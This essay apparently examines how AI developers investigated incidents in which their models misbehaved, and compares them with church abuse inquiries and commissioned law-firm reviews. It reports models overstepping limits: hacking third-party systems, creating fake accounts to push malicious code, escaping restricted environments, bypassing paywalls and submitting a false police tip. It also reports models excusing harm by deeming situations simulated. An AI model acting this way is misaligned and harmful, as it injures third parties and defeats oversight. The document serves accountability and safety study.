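Four incidents are too few to measure a tendency, so Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario in which an AI auditor played the outside world. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

Anthropic presents the newer models as an improvement. They did better than Mythos 5, which was by far the worst model in the test, but no better than two older models, Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%), even though Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had caused incidents of their own. Anthropic warns against using the test to rank models precisely, and some of these differences may be noise. The newer models did better on other tests. In one that gave models a reason to break out of a restricted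 environment, Mythos 5 tried to escape in about 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

A more basic problem with all these percentages is that Anthropic can't tell from them how often a model would take severely harmful actions against real people. In every run with such an action, the model had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably pushed the rates up.

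Anthropic then looked for the cause in its training data and found no single cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 3% of training episodes for recent models, but they did not become more common during training, so training was not obviously rewarding them. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the ground that its surroundings were simulated, which was true during training. A model trained mostly in simulations may well learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

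The investigation turned up a training decision that Anthropic now calls a mistake. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included early exercises designed to teach the model to accept failure and respect limits, for example by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only for stopping. The second left them out. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, and now says that removing the exercises probably made Mythos 5 less aligned. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

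An outsider reading transcripts could not have discovered this, because it requires knowledge of a version that Anthropic never released. It is also embarrassing, since it means the company preferred the more convenient model. Both facts make the admission believable and show how much investigators miss when the terms of their investigation exclude training, as at OpenAI.

### A second investigation of the same model

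AISI's own incident is the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's reading of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real harm resulted.

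AISI and Anthropic analysed the case separately and both published on 23 October. For AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. This closely matches what Anthropic had found in September. Järviniemi and colleagues also saw similar behaviour in other companies' models, though less of it.

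The agreement is more credible because the two organisations had different reasons to bias the result. The finding that the model was at fault suited AISI, which had run the test and left internet access open. Anthropic sells the model and would have benefited from a finding that the test was at fault. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed, however, over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. If the models did detect the tests, Anthropic's replication figures could overstate how much their behaviour has improved.

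### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In September Anthropic said its search had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This did not rule out less severe cases, and on 9 October Anthropic published some. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had notified every agency and briefed the White House.

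Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names readers cannot check whether "minimal" is accurate, except in one case that the victim discussed publicly.

On 18 July Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing of this until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date Anthropic told them as 7 October, 81 days after the event.

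The police then searched their records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to officers. In this case, then, someone other than Anthropic confirmed that the practical effect was small. The department was still angry. It said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must stop their systems from submitting false information to the police. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also reported the department's complaint that Anthropic had not informed it for months.

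The delay matters even though the spam filter stopped the tip. A false tip can cause harm within days if a detective follows it up or tells a family about it. Had this one got through, the police would have had no way of knowing for nearly three months that a machine had written it. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company says it is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

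### How much credit the revision deserves

Anthropic reopened a case that it had already explained to the public, which an organisation intent on protecting itself would have had little reason to do. It replaced a comfortable explanation with an uncomfortable one, raised its own risk rating, disclosed the choice between two versions of Mythos 5 and released the worst transcript so that others could dispute its reading. Most of the facts it had given in July still held.

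On the other hand, the July report's main errors all made Anthropic look better. The count of incidents was too low. The explanation was too kind to the models, and the research model's decision to stop looked more dependable than it was. The July description of the Opus 4.7 attack mentioned that Claude had extracted information, while the September one added that it had changed records and deleted a user's account. (Two small slips in the September report went the other way. Anthropic corrected them the next day, having overstated how long the malicious package was available and how many systems the research model had entered.)

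Haste can explain the errors without bad faith, but not why they all leaned the same way. People tend to stop investigating when they reach an answer they can accept. A wrongly configured test was an easy answer to accept, since engineers know how to fix a test and the fault casts little doubt on the product. If the first reading had been that Claude was dangerously reckless, someone would probably have asked for more experiments before publication.

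Outsiders also contributed to each stage. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the July search, preparations for METR led Anthropic to the fourth incident, and AISI's case undermined the explanation that Claude had been misled about internet access. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have revised its account without them, which limits how well its conduct here predicts what it would do about an incident that no outsider knew of.

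A corrected explanation does not always replace the first one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which covered the September report, summed up the cause as "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." That is close to the July explanation, which Anthropic had just withdrawn. If a developer needs a week to establish what its model did and six more to work out why, it would do better to publish what happened without giving a cause until it has worked one out.

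### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. As written, these terms are much broader than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood.

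In July Anthropic had also said that the review would include the ability to run the relevant models, but it did not repeat this when it described the signed agreement in September. This access matters because the re-runs produced the best evidence about Mythos 5, and an investigator who can only read transcripts has to take Anthropic's word for the re-run results. With it, METR could repeat the key experiment, or show the fresh copies the original prompt and see how much of the 79% remains. It could also study the Opus 4.6 incident, which Anthropic examined only briefly.

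The eight-week period that began with the September announcement ended on 4 November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), released on 20 October, is a separate, lighter review based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report.

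## What child abuse inquiries found about institutions that handled their own cases

OpenAI and Anthropic have been investigating serious incidents in public view for only a few months, which is too short a time to learn how a developer behaves when nobody outside knows about an incident. Churches, schools and children's homes handled complaints of child sexual abuse internally for decades, and public inquiries later examined their files. The harm in those cases was far worse than anything an AI model did in 2026, so the comparison concerns only how institutions treat evidence against themselves.

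### Three inquiries with legal powers

The Irish government set up the Dublin Archdiocese Commission of Investigation in March 2006, chaired by Judge Yvonne Murphy, to examine how church and state authorities had responded to complaints against Catholic priests in Dublin between 1975 and 2004. It was not asked to decide whether each complaint was true. Its report, usually called the Murphy Report, came out in November 2009. The commission identified 102 priests within its remit and studied a sample of 46. Complaints against those 46 concerned more than 320 children. The commission held 145 formal hearings and obtained almost 100,000 documents, most of them from the archdiocese.

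The commission had legal powers to demand evidence, and it needed them even though the archbishop at the time, Diarmuid Martin, was cooperating. The archdiocese claimed legal privilege over about 5,000 documents, meaning that they contained or sought legal advice and so could stay confidential. Martin offered to release many of them, but he thought he needed the consent of others, including his predecessor, Cardinal Desmond Connell, and he could not get it. After about two months the commission ordered the archdiocese to hand over the documents. Connell went to court to stop the commission from reading them, then dropped the case, by which time the commission had lost about four months of work. An investigator hired by the archdiocese would have had no legal power to demand the documents and might never have seen them.

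The commission had no powers outside Ireland. It asked the Vatican office responsible for such cases for information, and later asked the Pope's ambassador in Ireland for documents. Neither replied to the commission, and it could not compel them to.

The commission found that, until at least the mid-1990s, the archdiocese put secrecy, avoiding scandal and protecting the Church's reputation and assets ahead of the welfare of children.

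Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, which Prime Minister Julia Gillard announced in November 2012, covered every kind of institution. As a federal royal commission, it could summon witnesses and demand documents. It held 57 public hearings and 8,013 private sessions, and read 1,344 written accounts. People reported abuse in more than 4,000 institutions, according to its *Final Report* (2017). The commission found that some leaders had thought their primary responsibility was to protect the institution's reputation and the accused person, and that institutions had often understated how serious complaints were.

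These failings also occurred outside churches. Of the survivors whose private sessions the Royal Commission had analysed, 59% described abuse in an institution run by a religious organisation, and 32% described abuse in one run by government. Survivors chose whether to come forward, so these figures cannot show which kind of institution was more dangerous.

The inquiry for England and Wales (IICSA) began in July 2014 without statutory powers. Seven months later, the government made it a statutory inquiry so that it could compel witnesses to appear. IICSA conducted 15 investigations, heard 725 witnesses and gathered nearly 2.5 million pages of evidence, according to *The Report of the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse* (2022). IICSA described protecting reputations ahead of children as "a frequent institutional reaction".

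IICSA also found that some of the Church of England's internal reviews of old cases were inaccurate and tended to minimise the offending. In the Diocese of Chichester, internal reviews failed to expose the nature and scale of the problem, and church leaders used them to pursue quarrels with one another. The reviews had no effect until 2011, when the Archbishop of Canterbury ordered a formal inspection of the diocese.

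### How institutions contained complaints

Church officials in Dublin often cited canon law, the Church's own legal code, as a reason for not informing the police about abuse. But the Dublin commission found that they did not apply that code either. Complaints kept inside the Church therefore usually reached no court of any kind. In 30 years the archdiocese held two canonical trials, both of which Archbishop Connell started despite strong opposition from one of its leading canon lawyers.

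Officials also tended to judge each complaint separately. Archbishop Dermot Ryan, who led the archdiocese until 1984, gave different problems to different people, apparently to restrict knowledge of them as much as possible. Someone investigating a second complaint about a priest might therefore not know about the first. Officials typically did not tell complainants when the priest they accused had already admitted abusing someone else. Some bishops did not see important documents about priests they had dealt with until they were preparing to give evidence to the commission.

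Transfers of the accused depended on the same lack of information. The commission found that the archdiocese had sent known abusers to other dioceses with untrue or misleading accounts of their past. It thought bishops had probably mentioned the problem in conversation but left it out of the written reference. IICSA found that the abbots responsible for two English Benedictine schools, Ampleforth and Downside, had several times confined a suspected abuser to the abbey or transferred him elsewhere when they should have gone to the police. The Australian inquiry also heard that the accused were often transferred and rarely reported to police.

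Poor records made all this easier, although the Dublin commission found some very good ones. Monsignor Alex Stenson, a senior administrator, wrote down almost every conversation he had about a complaint, and the commission thought he had investigated complaints "superbly". Bishop James Kavanagh played a major part in several cases, but the commission found only one written report by him from the time. State bodies also kept poor records. The police had lost or destroyed some of their older files. The health service filed cases under the child's name, so a search for accused priests could have meant checking as many as 180,000 files by hand.

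Insurers and lawyers had mixed effects. The archdiocese bought its first insurance against abuse claims in 1987, for a premium of £515, when it knew of allegations or concerns about roughly 20 priests. According to the evidence the commission heard, it gave the insurer no indication of this. The policy required the archbishop to remove a priest from the relevant duties as soon as an investigation found substantial grounds for a likely claim, which was more than the archdiocese was doing. But in 1989 the insurer also advised other Irish bishops to tell only those who needed to know that such cover existed, in case the news encouraged more claims. When victims sued, the archdiocese never admitted liability.

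Officials of the archdiocese told the commission that they were on a "learning curve" about abuse until the late 1990s. The commission treated the insurance policy as evidence against this claim, reasoning that an organisation does not insure itself against a danger it knows nothing about.

None of Dublin's archbishops reported the abuse they knew of to the police in the 1960s, 1970s or 1980s. In November 1995 Connell allowed the archdiocese to give the police the names of 17 priests, although it knew of complaints against at least 28. A police officer who received that list could not have told that it was incomplete. The police were also at fault, because some senior officers regarded priests as outside their remit and some passed complaints to the archdiocese instead of investigating them.

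The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA) concluded that urging institutions to do better would not be enough, because the temptation to keep the authorities out was too strong. It recommended a legal duty to report abuse and new public bodies for child protection. It reasoned that an allegation is harder to suppress once a second organisation knows about it.

### The case of Ivan Payne

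Several of these steps appear in the Dublin commission's findings on one priest, Father Ivan Payne. Archbishop Ryan relied on a psychiatric report about Payne that was clearly based on inaccurate information. Bishop Dermot O'Mahony allowed this, and Connell relied on the same report years later. Ryan refused to promote Payne to a senior post in the Church's marriage court, but Ryan's successor, Kevin McNamara, gave him the job. When Payne moved to Sutton, in Dublin, nobody told the other priests there about his past.

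The complaint against Payne became known in 1991, and Connell let him continue in ministry. In 1993 Payne paid compensation to the complainant, Andrew Madden, with the help of a loan from the archdiocese. The loan received considerable publicity in the mid-1990s, as other people began to bring claims. Payne ceased to be a priest in 2004.

The psychiatric report is the part of the case most relevant to outside investigations. Two archbishops could cite it as an outside professional's opinion, but it was only as reliable as the information it was based on. The commission found that treatment centres in other cases also did not always receive a priest's full history, which "inevitably resulted in useless reports". The archdiocese sometimes used these reports as an excuse to return the priest to unsupervised work.

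METR and Redwood faced a similar risk with the transcripts that OpenAI chose for them. Unlike a clinician who does not know that a file is missing, they could test whether the set was complete and tell the public what they had not seen.

### Institutional betrayal

In *Institutional Betrayal*, the psychologists Carly Smith and Jennifer Freyd use the title phrase for harm that an institution causes to someone who trusts or depends on it. The harm can come from an action, such as punishing a complainant, or from an omission, such as failing to interview the accused promptly. The person affected often can't tell whether it was an isolated lapse or part of a system. Smith and Freyd think such harm is more likely to go unchecked where an institution values its performance or reputation above its members' wellbeing. They add that, once the facts come out, concealment usually damages the reputation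 it was meant to protect.

The original study, *Dangerous Safe Havens* (Smith and Freyd, 2013), surveyed 345 women at one American university. Of the 233 who reported an unwanted sexual experience, 46% said that an institution had contributed in at least one of seven ways. The most common complaint, from 21.5%, was that the institution had created an environment in which such experiences seemed like no big deal. Only 8.6% said the institution had covered up the experience and 2.1% that it had punished them, so the 46% figure doesn't measure how often institutions conceal abuse.

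Smith and Freyd found that the link between unwanted experiences and symptoms such as anxiety was stronger among women who also reported institutional betrayal. They describe this pattern for four of the six groups of symptoms they measured, but their table marks only two of those four results as statistically significant. Women who reported more betrayal did not have worse symptoms once they accounted for the unwanted experiences. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether institutions made the women's symptoms worse or women in more distress judged the institutions more harshly.

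A later study, *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal*, similarly found that, among people who had experienced sexual harassment at work, betrayal by the employer predicted symptoms of depression even after allowing for gender and earlier trauma. The association looks real, but the evidence that betrayal causes the symptoms is weaker.

The concept fits AI incidents only in part. Hugging Face did not depend on OpenAI for its safety, and its own engineers could investigate the attack. Someone who relies on a chatbot for advice, comes to harm and then complains to its developer is closer to the people Smith and Freyd describe. Their point about isolated and systemic failures applies more widely. The Philadelphia police, for example, knew of one false tip, and only Anthropic could find out whether Claude had submitted others.

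### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Developers control the evidence about their models at least as tightly as the archdiocese controlled its files. They do have one advantage, because computers normally record an agent's actions automatically, whereas Kavanagh could choose not to leave notes. People can still lose or delete these records, as OpenAI's security team did when it accidentally erased the agents' first message board.

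The Dublin commission trusted documents written at the time more than later recollections, because the writers had never expected outsiders to read them. A model's chain of thought is likewise better evidence if training has not taught the model to make it look acceptable. The same reasoning applies to employees' messages, but staff may write less down if outside investigations become routine. A rule that gives investigators access to records would therefore have to specify which records a developer must create.

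In both cases, the people harmed are also outside the institution. Families in Dublin belonged to the Church but could not see its files or influence its decisions. Hugging Face had no say at OpenAI either, but it could analyse its own servers and announce the break-in publicly. The person whose private information an early Claude Opus 4.6 read in January had no such means. The comparison with the Church is therefore stronger for individuals like this than for technology companies.

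Churches and AI developers both benefit when an investigation of their own conduct reaches a mild finding, but there is much stronger evidence that this has affected how the churches behaved. The Dublin commission had decades of internal papers in which officials put the Church's reputation first. The evidence on AI developers is a handful of published reports. The early ones erred in the companies' favour, but that does not show that anyone decided to hide something. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the day after it found the stolen credentials, while the Dublin archdiocese waited decades to give the police a partial list of accused priests.

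The habit of judging each case alone may be the most useful warning for developers, because it can do damage even when nobody wants to conceal anything. OpenAI's staff had come across the agents' message board twice before July, but the leaders of that month's security response did not know about it or did not understand it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI divided up knowledge on purpose, as Ryan seems to have done, but the effect was similar.

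Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a general tendency to ignore limits, and that a certain kind of incident is five times as likely if it does. After one such incident the reviewer should raise the estimate to

5 / (5 + 9) ≈ 36%

and after three to

125 / (125 + 9) ≈ 93%

Three reviewers who each see only one incident will each reach just 36%, and each can reasonably call the case inconclusive. The calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, and three failures from one badly configured test would be weaker evidence. Even so, it shows how much was lost because OpenAI's agreement with METR left out any wider pattern.

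The comparison is weaker in other respects. A model is a product that its developer can run again. Nobody could put a priest back into the same situation a hundred times and count how often he offended, but Anthropic did roughly that with Mythos 5, and the results overturned its own explanation. An outsider with access to the model could repeat the experiment, so a developer's account is in principle much easier to check than a bishop's, although the developer still decides who gets access.

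The Dublin commission also found that the Church had protected priests as its most important members. AI developers are unlikely to feel that kind of loyalty to a model, and they can withdraw one without a trial. But they have a financial reason to be lenient with a model that customers pay for. Transferring a priest was so dangerous because people in the new parish did not know the priest's history. A developer can avoid this by publishing what it knows of a model's record when it releases the model. Anthropic did some of this when it raised its risk rating in the document accompanying Mythos 5.1.

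Another argument in the developers' favour is that they need to understand why their models misbehave. A company whose agents break into other people's servers will struggle to sell those agents to businesses, and it cannot fix the behaviour without knowing the cause. This is a good reason to expect serious internal research, such as Anthropic's September analysis, but a much weaker reason to expect disclosure, because an institution can find out the truth about a case without telling anyone outside. Stenson investigated well for the archdiocese and generally believed the complainants, but he did not tell them so, and he had no power to decide what happened to the priest.

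In one respect the comparison makes AI developers' position look better than it is. People who were abused as children usually knew who had abused them, even if many could not speak about it until they were adults. The inquiries depended on them, as did earlier journalists and police officers. Someone harmed by an AI agent may see only a strange login or a false message. Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, and the Philadelphia police learned only from Anthropic about the false tip they had received. If a developer stays silent about such a case, there may be no complainant to reveal it.

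### What the inquiries cannot show

These inquiries investigated institutions where people already suspected failure. When the Royal Commission found a significant concentration of abuse in one institution, it could bring that institution forward to a public hearing. IICSA chose cases partly because they seemed typical of a pattern and partly because they were likely to produce useful conclusions. The Dublin sample is better than most, since the 46 priests were meant to represent all 102 within the commission's remit. It supports general claims about how that archdiocese treated complaints, but provides little evidence about dioceses that no government had reason to investigate.

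The inquiries are strong evidence of how self-investigation fails, but almost no evidence of how often it fails. A school that called the police on the day of the first complaint would have given an inquiry little to examine. Suppose that 10,000 institutions received complaints and an inquiry studied 50 that had covered them up. Its report could be the same whether the total number of cover-ups was 200 or 5,000. The inquiries therefore can't show that AI developers are probably hiding incidents.

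Inquiries can also understate the problem, because the most successful cover-ups never reach them. IICSA concluded in nearly every investigation that the true scale of abuse was probably greater than the records showed. The public record of AI incidents in 2026 is limited in the same way, because it includes only those that a victim noticed or a developer chose to disclose.

Still, the inquiries found that institutions had taken the same steps in three countries, and in state-run homes as well as churches. The Dublin commission noted that the attorney general of Massachusetts had reached much the same conclusion about the Catholic archdiocese of Boston. It is therefore hard to blame the pattern on one bad archbishop or one country's laws.

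The Dublin archdiocese did improve. It began reporting new complaints to the police in 1996, and by 2009 the commission was satisfied that its procedures worked. The commission still worried that they depended heavily on two people, the archbishop and the head of the child protection service, and might not last under less committed successors. AI developers' good conduct in 2026 has the same weakness. OpenAI invited METR's team back twice because the people in charge that August were willing to, and their successors may not be.

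## Investigations by law firms that the institution hired

A university or company that faces a scandal often hires a law firm and announces an independent review. This is a commissioned investigation, like the one METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI, but the client can often use the law on lawyers' confidentiality to keep the findings from courts and prosecutors as well as from the public.

Two well-known examples concern Larry Nassar, a doctor who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women between the early 1990s and 2016, mostly under the guise of medical treatment. He worked for Michigan State University and treated the US women's gymnastics team, so both the university and the US Olympic Committee had to account for what their people had known. Baylor University in Texas hired lawyers to investigate its handling of sexual assault reports, some of them about football players.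 OpenAI's board hired a law firm after the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. That case shows how a leading AI developer handled an inquiry into its own leadership, though it did not involve misbehaviour by models.

### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer that were made to obtain legal advice. The privilege belongs to the client, who can waive it at any time. A related protection covers work product, meaning material that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, such as interview notes and analyses. American courts have applied privilege to internal investigations since at least 1981, when the Supreme Court decided Upjohn, a case about a company's inquiry into possible bribes to foreign governments. A company can therefore hire a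 law firm to find out what went wrong and lawfully refuse to disclose what the firm tells it.

Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Opposing lawyers can still ask employees what they saw, and an AI developer could not make its transcripts privileged just by giving copies to its lawyers. The lawyers' interpretation of the transcripts would probably be privileged. Hiring a technical expert through lawyers can extend the protection to the expert's work. OpenAI's outside lawyers engaged CrowdStrike after the Hugging Face attack, whether or not that was the purpose.

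A client needs privilege only to withhold material from someone with the power to demand it. The client can usually keep an inquiry from the public by not publishing it.

### Michigan State and its lawyer's assurance

Michigan State fired Larry Nassar in September 2016 and within weeks hired the firm of Patrick Fitzgerald, a former federal prosecutor. The university said publicly that it would act promptly on whatever it learned from the firm's review. But Fitzgerald was also defending the university against the women suing over Nassar's abuse, according to Michigan Public's *Schuette calls on MSU president to release findings of Larry Nassar investigation* (2017). When the state attorney general, Bill Schuette, asked for the findings in December 2017, the university said it had never intended to make them public.

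In a letter to Schuette, quoted in ClickOnDetroit's *Attorney* (2017), Fitzgerald wrote that "we believe the evidence will show that no MSU official believed" Nassar had committed sexual abuse before 2016. A defence lawyer might use similar words in an opening statement at trial.

The following month the university's trustees asked Schuette to investigate, and said they were confident in the earlier reviews, including those by outside counsel (Michigan Public, 2018). Schuette appointed William Forsyth as special counsel. In *Status of the Independent Special Counsel's Investigation*, Forsyth (2018) disclosed that Fitzgerald had written no report. He concluded that the university had hired Fitzgerald to prepare it for the coming lawsuits and protect it in them.

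Forsyth's team interviewed more than 280 survivors. Thirteen of them said they had told an identifiable university employee about Nassar around the time of the abuse, the earliest in 1997 and the latest in 2015. Nearly all the employees denied this or could not remember it. Forsyth concluded that eleven employees had failed to report what they heard.

One complaint did reach the university's office for sex discrimination cases, in 2014. The official in charge asked three doctors, all colleagues of Nassar, whether his treatment was medically legitimate, but she did not tell them exactly what the patient had described. They assured her that it was, the university cleared Nassar, and he went on to assault other patients.

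Fitzgerald's sentence could still be true. Perhaps no official believed that Nassar was an abuser. Forsyth found no evidence that employees had conspired to hide the abuse, and he thought Nassar had misled them much as he had misled his patients. But the public wanted to know whether anyone had received a warning and what they had done about it, and a statement about officials' beliefs does not answer that. Defence lawyers are supposed to choose the true statement that helps their client most, but anyone who mistook this one for the conclusion of an investigation would have been badly misinformed.

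### Six years of argument over documents

The trustees had promised Forsyth full cooperation, but the university's lawyers sat in on his interviews with employees and stopped some of them from answering questions. In one email he received, the head of communications told a trustee to copy in the university's lawyer to "maintain privilege", although the message asked for no legal advice. The lawyers led Forsyth to think they had withheld or redacted about 1,500 documents. After he obtained a search warrant, the university admitted that the number was 7,651. It released almost a thousand of these. A judge ordered it to produce 177 more, and it was still contesting that order when Forsyth reported in December 2018.

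Michigan State finally handed over more than 6,000 documents in 2024, and Schuette's successor, Dana Nessel, reopened the investigation. She found nothing incriminating, which she called surprising, according to the Associated Press' *Authorities find no smoking gun in Nassar records* (2024). MIRS's *Nessel Closes MSU, Nassar Investigation; Releases Documents* reports that she considered the university's use of privilege improper but not illegal, so she could not seek a penalty.

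The surviving documents do not completely clear the university. In 2017 a senior official ended a long email to the president by saying he would delete it after sending it, and Forsyth thought officials had probably destroyed other relevant messages. Still, it seems that the files would have done Michigan State little harm, and that it lost much of its reputation by withholding them for six years.

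Outsiders should therefore be careful about treating a refusal to publish as a confession. Suppose half of all privileged inquiries turn up something seriously bad. If clients kept only the bad findings secret, silence would give them away. But lawyers who expect a lawsuit tend to advise silence whatever the findings are. If clients withhold 90% of bad findings and 70% of clean ones, an outsider who hears nothing should put the chance of a bad finding at

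90 / (90 + 70) ≈ 56%

which is barely higher than before. The figures are invented, but the point holds whenever innocent clients are nearly as secretive as guilty ones. The guilty ones benefit, because they are hard to pick out.

### Baylor's summary and its legal cost

Baylor's regents, who govern the university, hired the law firm Pepper Hamilton in August 2015 to conduct what they called an independent and external review. The engagement letter did not mention lawsuits. About five months later, the two sides amended it to state that all the work was in anticipation of litigation and therefore privileged.

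The lawyers presented their findings orally in May 2016, including in one session of about ten hours with a group of regents. Two regents defended this choice in the Baptist Standard's *Written Pepper Hamilton report could have delayed action, Baylor regents say* (2016), saying a written report could have taken another nine months. Delay is a reasonable concern when students may be in danger, but it does not explain why the lawyers could not have written a full report afterwards.

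On 26 May Baylor published 105 recommendations and a 13-page statement, the Baylor University Board of Regents' *Findings of Fact*. The regents admitted a "fundamental failure" to carry out federal law on sex discrimination. Football staff had met with women who reported assaults, or with their parents, and had not passed the reports on. In one case, administrators had retaliated against a complainant. Baylor University (2016) announced the same day that it was suspending the head football coach, Art Briles, and intended to dismiss him, and that Ken Starr would no longer be president.

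These are serious admissions, and Baylor deserves credit for making them. But the regents chose which findings were "salient", and readers could not check what the regents had left out, including anything about the regents themselves. According to the minutes of the Baylor Faculty Senate (2016), one faculty member wanted a written report and pointed out that the same firm had given Occidental College a long executive summary.

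For years it was unclear whether Baylor already had a written report. Women suing the university found references to a "draft report" in emails and billing records that Baylor did not produce until 2019. Leslie Gomez, one of the lawyers who had led the review, testified that the references were to notes for the presentation and an internal document, and that no fuller narrative report existed. The judge made no specific finding on the matter, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Jane Doe 1, et al. v. Baylor University* (2020).

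The women suing Baylor University also wanted the investigation files. In *Doe 1 et al v. Baylor University* (2017), the US District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled that attorney-client privilege had covered the law firm's review, but that Baylor had waived it by publishing so much detail. The waiver extended to everything Baylor had given the lawyers for the investigation. The lawyers' work product remained protected until 2020, when the court found that Baylor could no longer withhold it because its defence in the lawsuit depended on the investigation. Presnell on Privileges' *Major Decision* (2020) reports that the order covered interview records, emails and the search terms the firm had used.

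The principle behind these rulings is fair, because a client shouldn't be able to quote its lawyers when they help and hide the rest. But a client that publicly explains what it learned may lose protection for the whole file, while one that offers a brief reassurance risks very little. The judge contrasted Baylor's 23 pages with an earlier case in which a company had waived nothing by writing in an email that its attorney had confirmed it was not infringing. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, was still drawing its clients' attention to the contrast between the two Baylor rulings.

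### WilmerHale's review at OpenAI

OpenAI published much less than Baylor did. According to OpenAI (2023), directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers selected the law firm WilmerHale and oversaw its work. Both had joined the board as part of Altman's return, so they were overseeing a review of his dismissal after the company had already reversed it.

WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The summary that OpenAI released in March 2024 is a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale found that the previous board had acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or finances. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the breakdown.

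When OpenAI's old board dismissed Altman, it said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it. WilmerHale concluded that this announcement accurately described the board's reasons. That establishes what the directors thought, but not whether they were right, which is what most outsiders wanted to know. Fitzgerald's letter had the same weakness, since it also described people's beliefs when the dispute was about what had happened.

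It is also unclear whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. OpenAI mentioned several briefings to the directors but no written report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) described the lawyers as submitting a report that OpenAI did not publish, but this is weak evidence because people often call an oral presentation a report. This matters because a later board, a regulator or a court could read a written report, but would have to rely on the notes and memories of those who heard an oral briefing.

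The review came up again in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where Musk objected that OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively. In March 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) that OpenAI's witnesses could tell the jury that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. That testimony would have required a "mini-trial" about the investigation itself. The judge did not criticise WilmerHale's work. But the public faced the problem she spared the jury, since people who read OpenAI's announcement learned that respected lawyers had looked into the matter but could not examine how.

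### The Olympic Committee's report

Part of the US Olympic Committee's board hired the law firm Ropes & Gray in February 2018. Two former prosecutors led the work. Their report, *The Constellation of Factors Underlying Larry Nassar's Abuse of Athletes* (McPhee and Dowden, 2018), lists the conditions they had settled before accepting. They would not act as anyone's lawyers. Privilege would not prevent them from releasing their factual findings, the complete report would be public, and nobody at the committee could direct its contents. Their firm had never represented the committee or USA Gymnastics, the sport's national federation, and promised not to do so for some years afterwards.

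The investigators found that the US Olympic Committee's chief executive, Scott Blackmun, learned in July 2015 that gymnasts had accused the national team's doctor, Larry Nassar, of sexual abuse. Blackmun did not tell the board or the committee's own athlete-protection staff, and the committee did nothing until a newspaper exposed Nassar in September 2016. In the meantime, Nassar abused dozens of girls and young women. Blackmun and Alan Ashley, the chief of sport performance, had each deleted an email that named Nassar.

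The investigators discovered that this email was missing from the files the committee had given them. The head of USA Gymnastics had sent it, and USA Gymnastics had supplied its own files, so the investigators could compare the two organisations' records. METR's team made a similar comparison at OpenAI, but OpenAI had supplied both sets of records.

| | Michigan State | Baylor | OpenAI | Olympic Committee |
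|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who opened it | The university | The regents | The board | Part of the board |
| Scope | Never published; served the legal defence | Handling of sexual violence reports over three academic years | Altman's removal and related governance issues | Who knew what and when, plus governance and culture |
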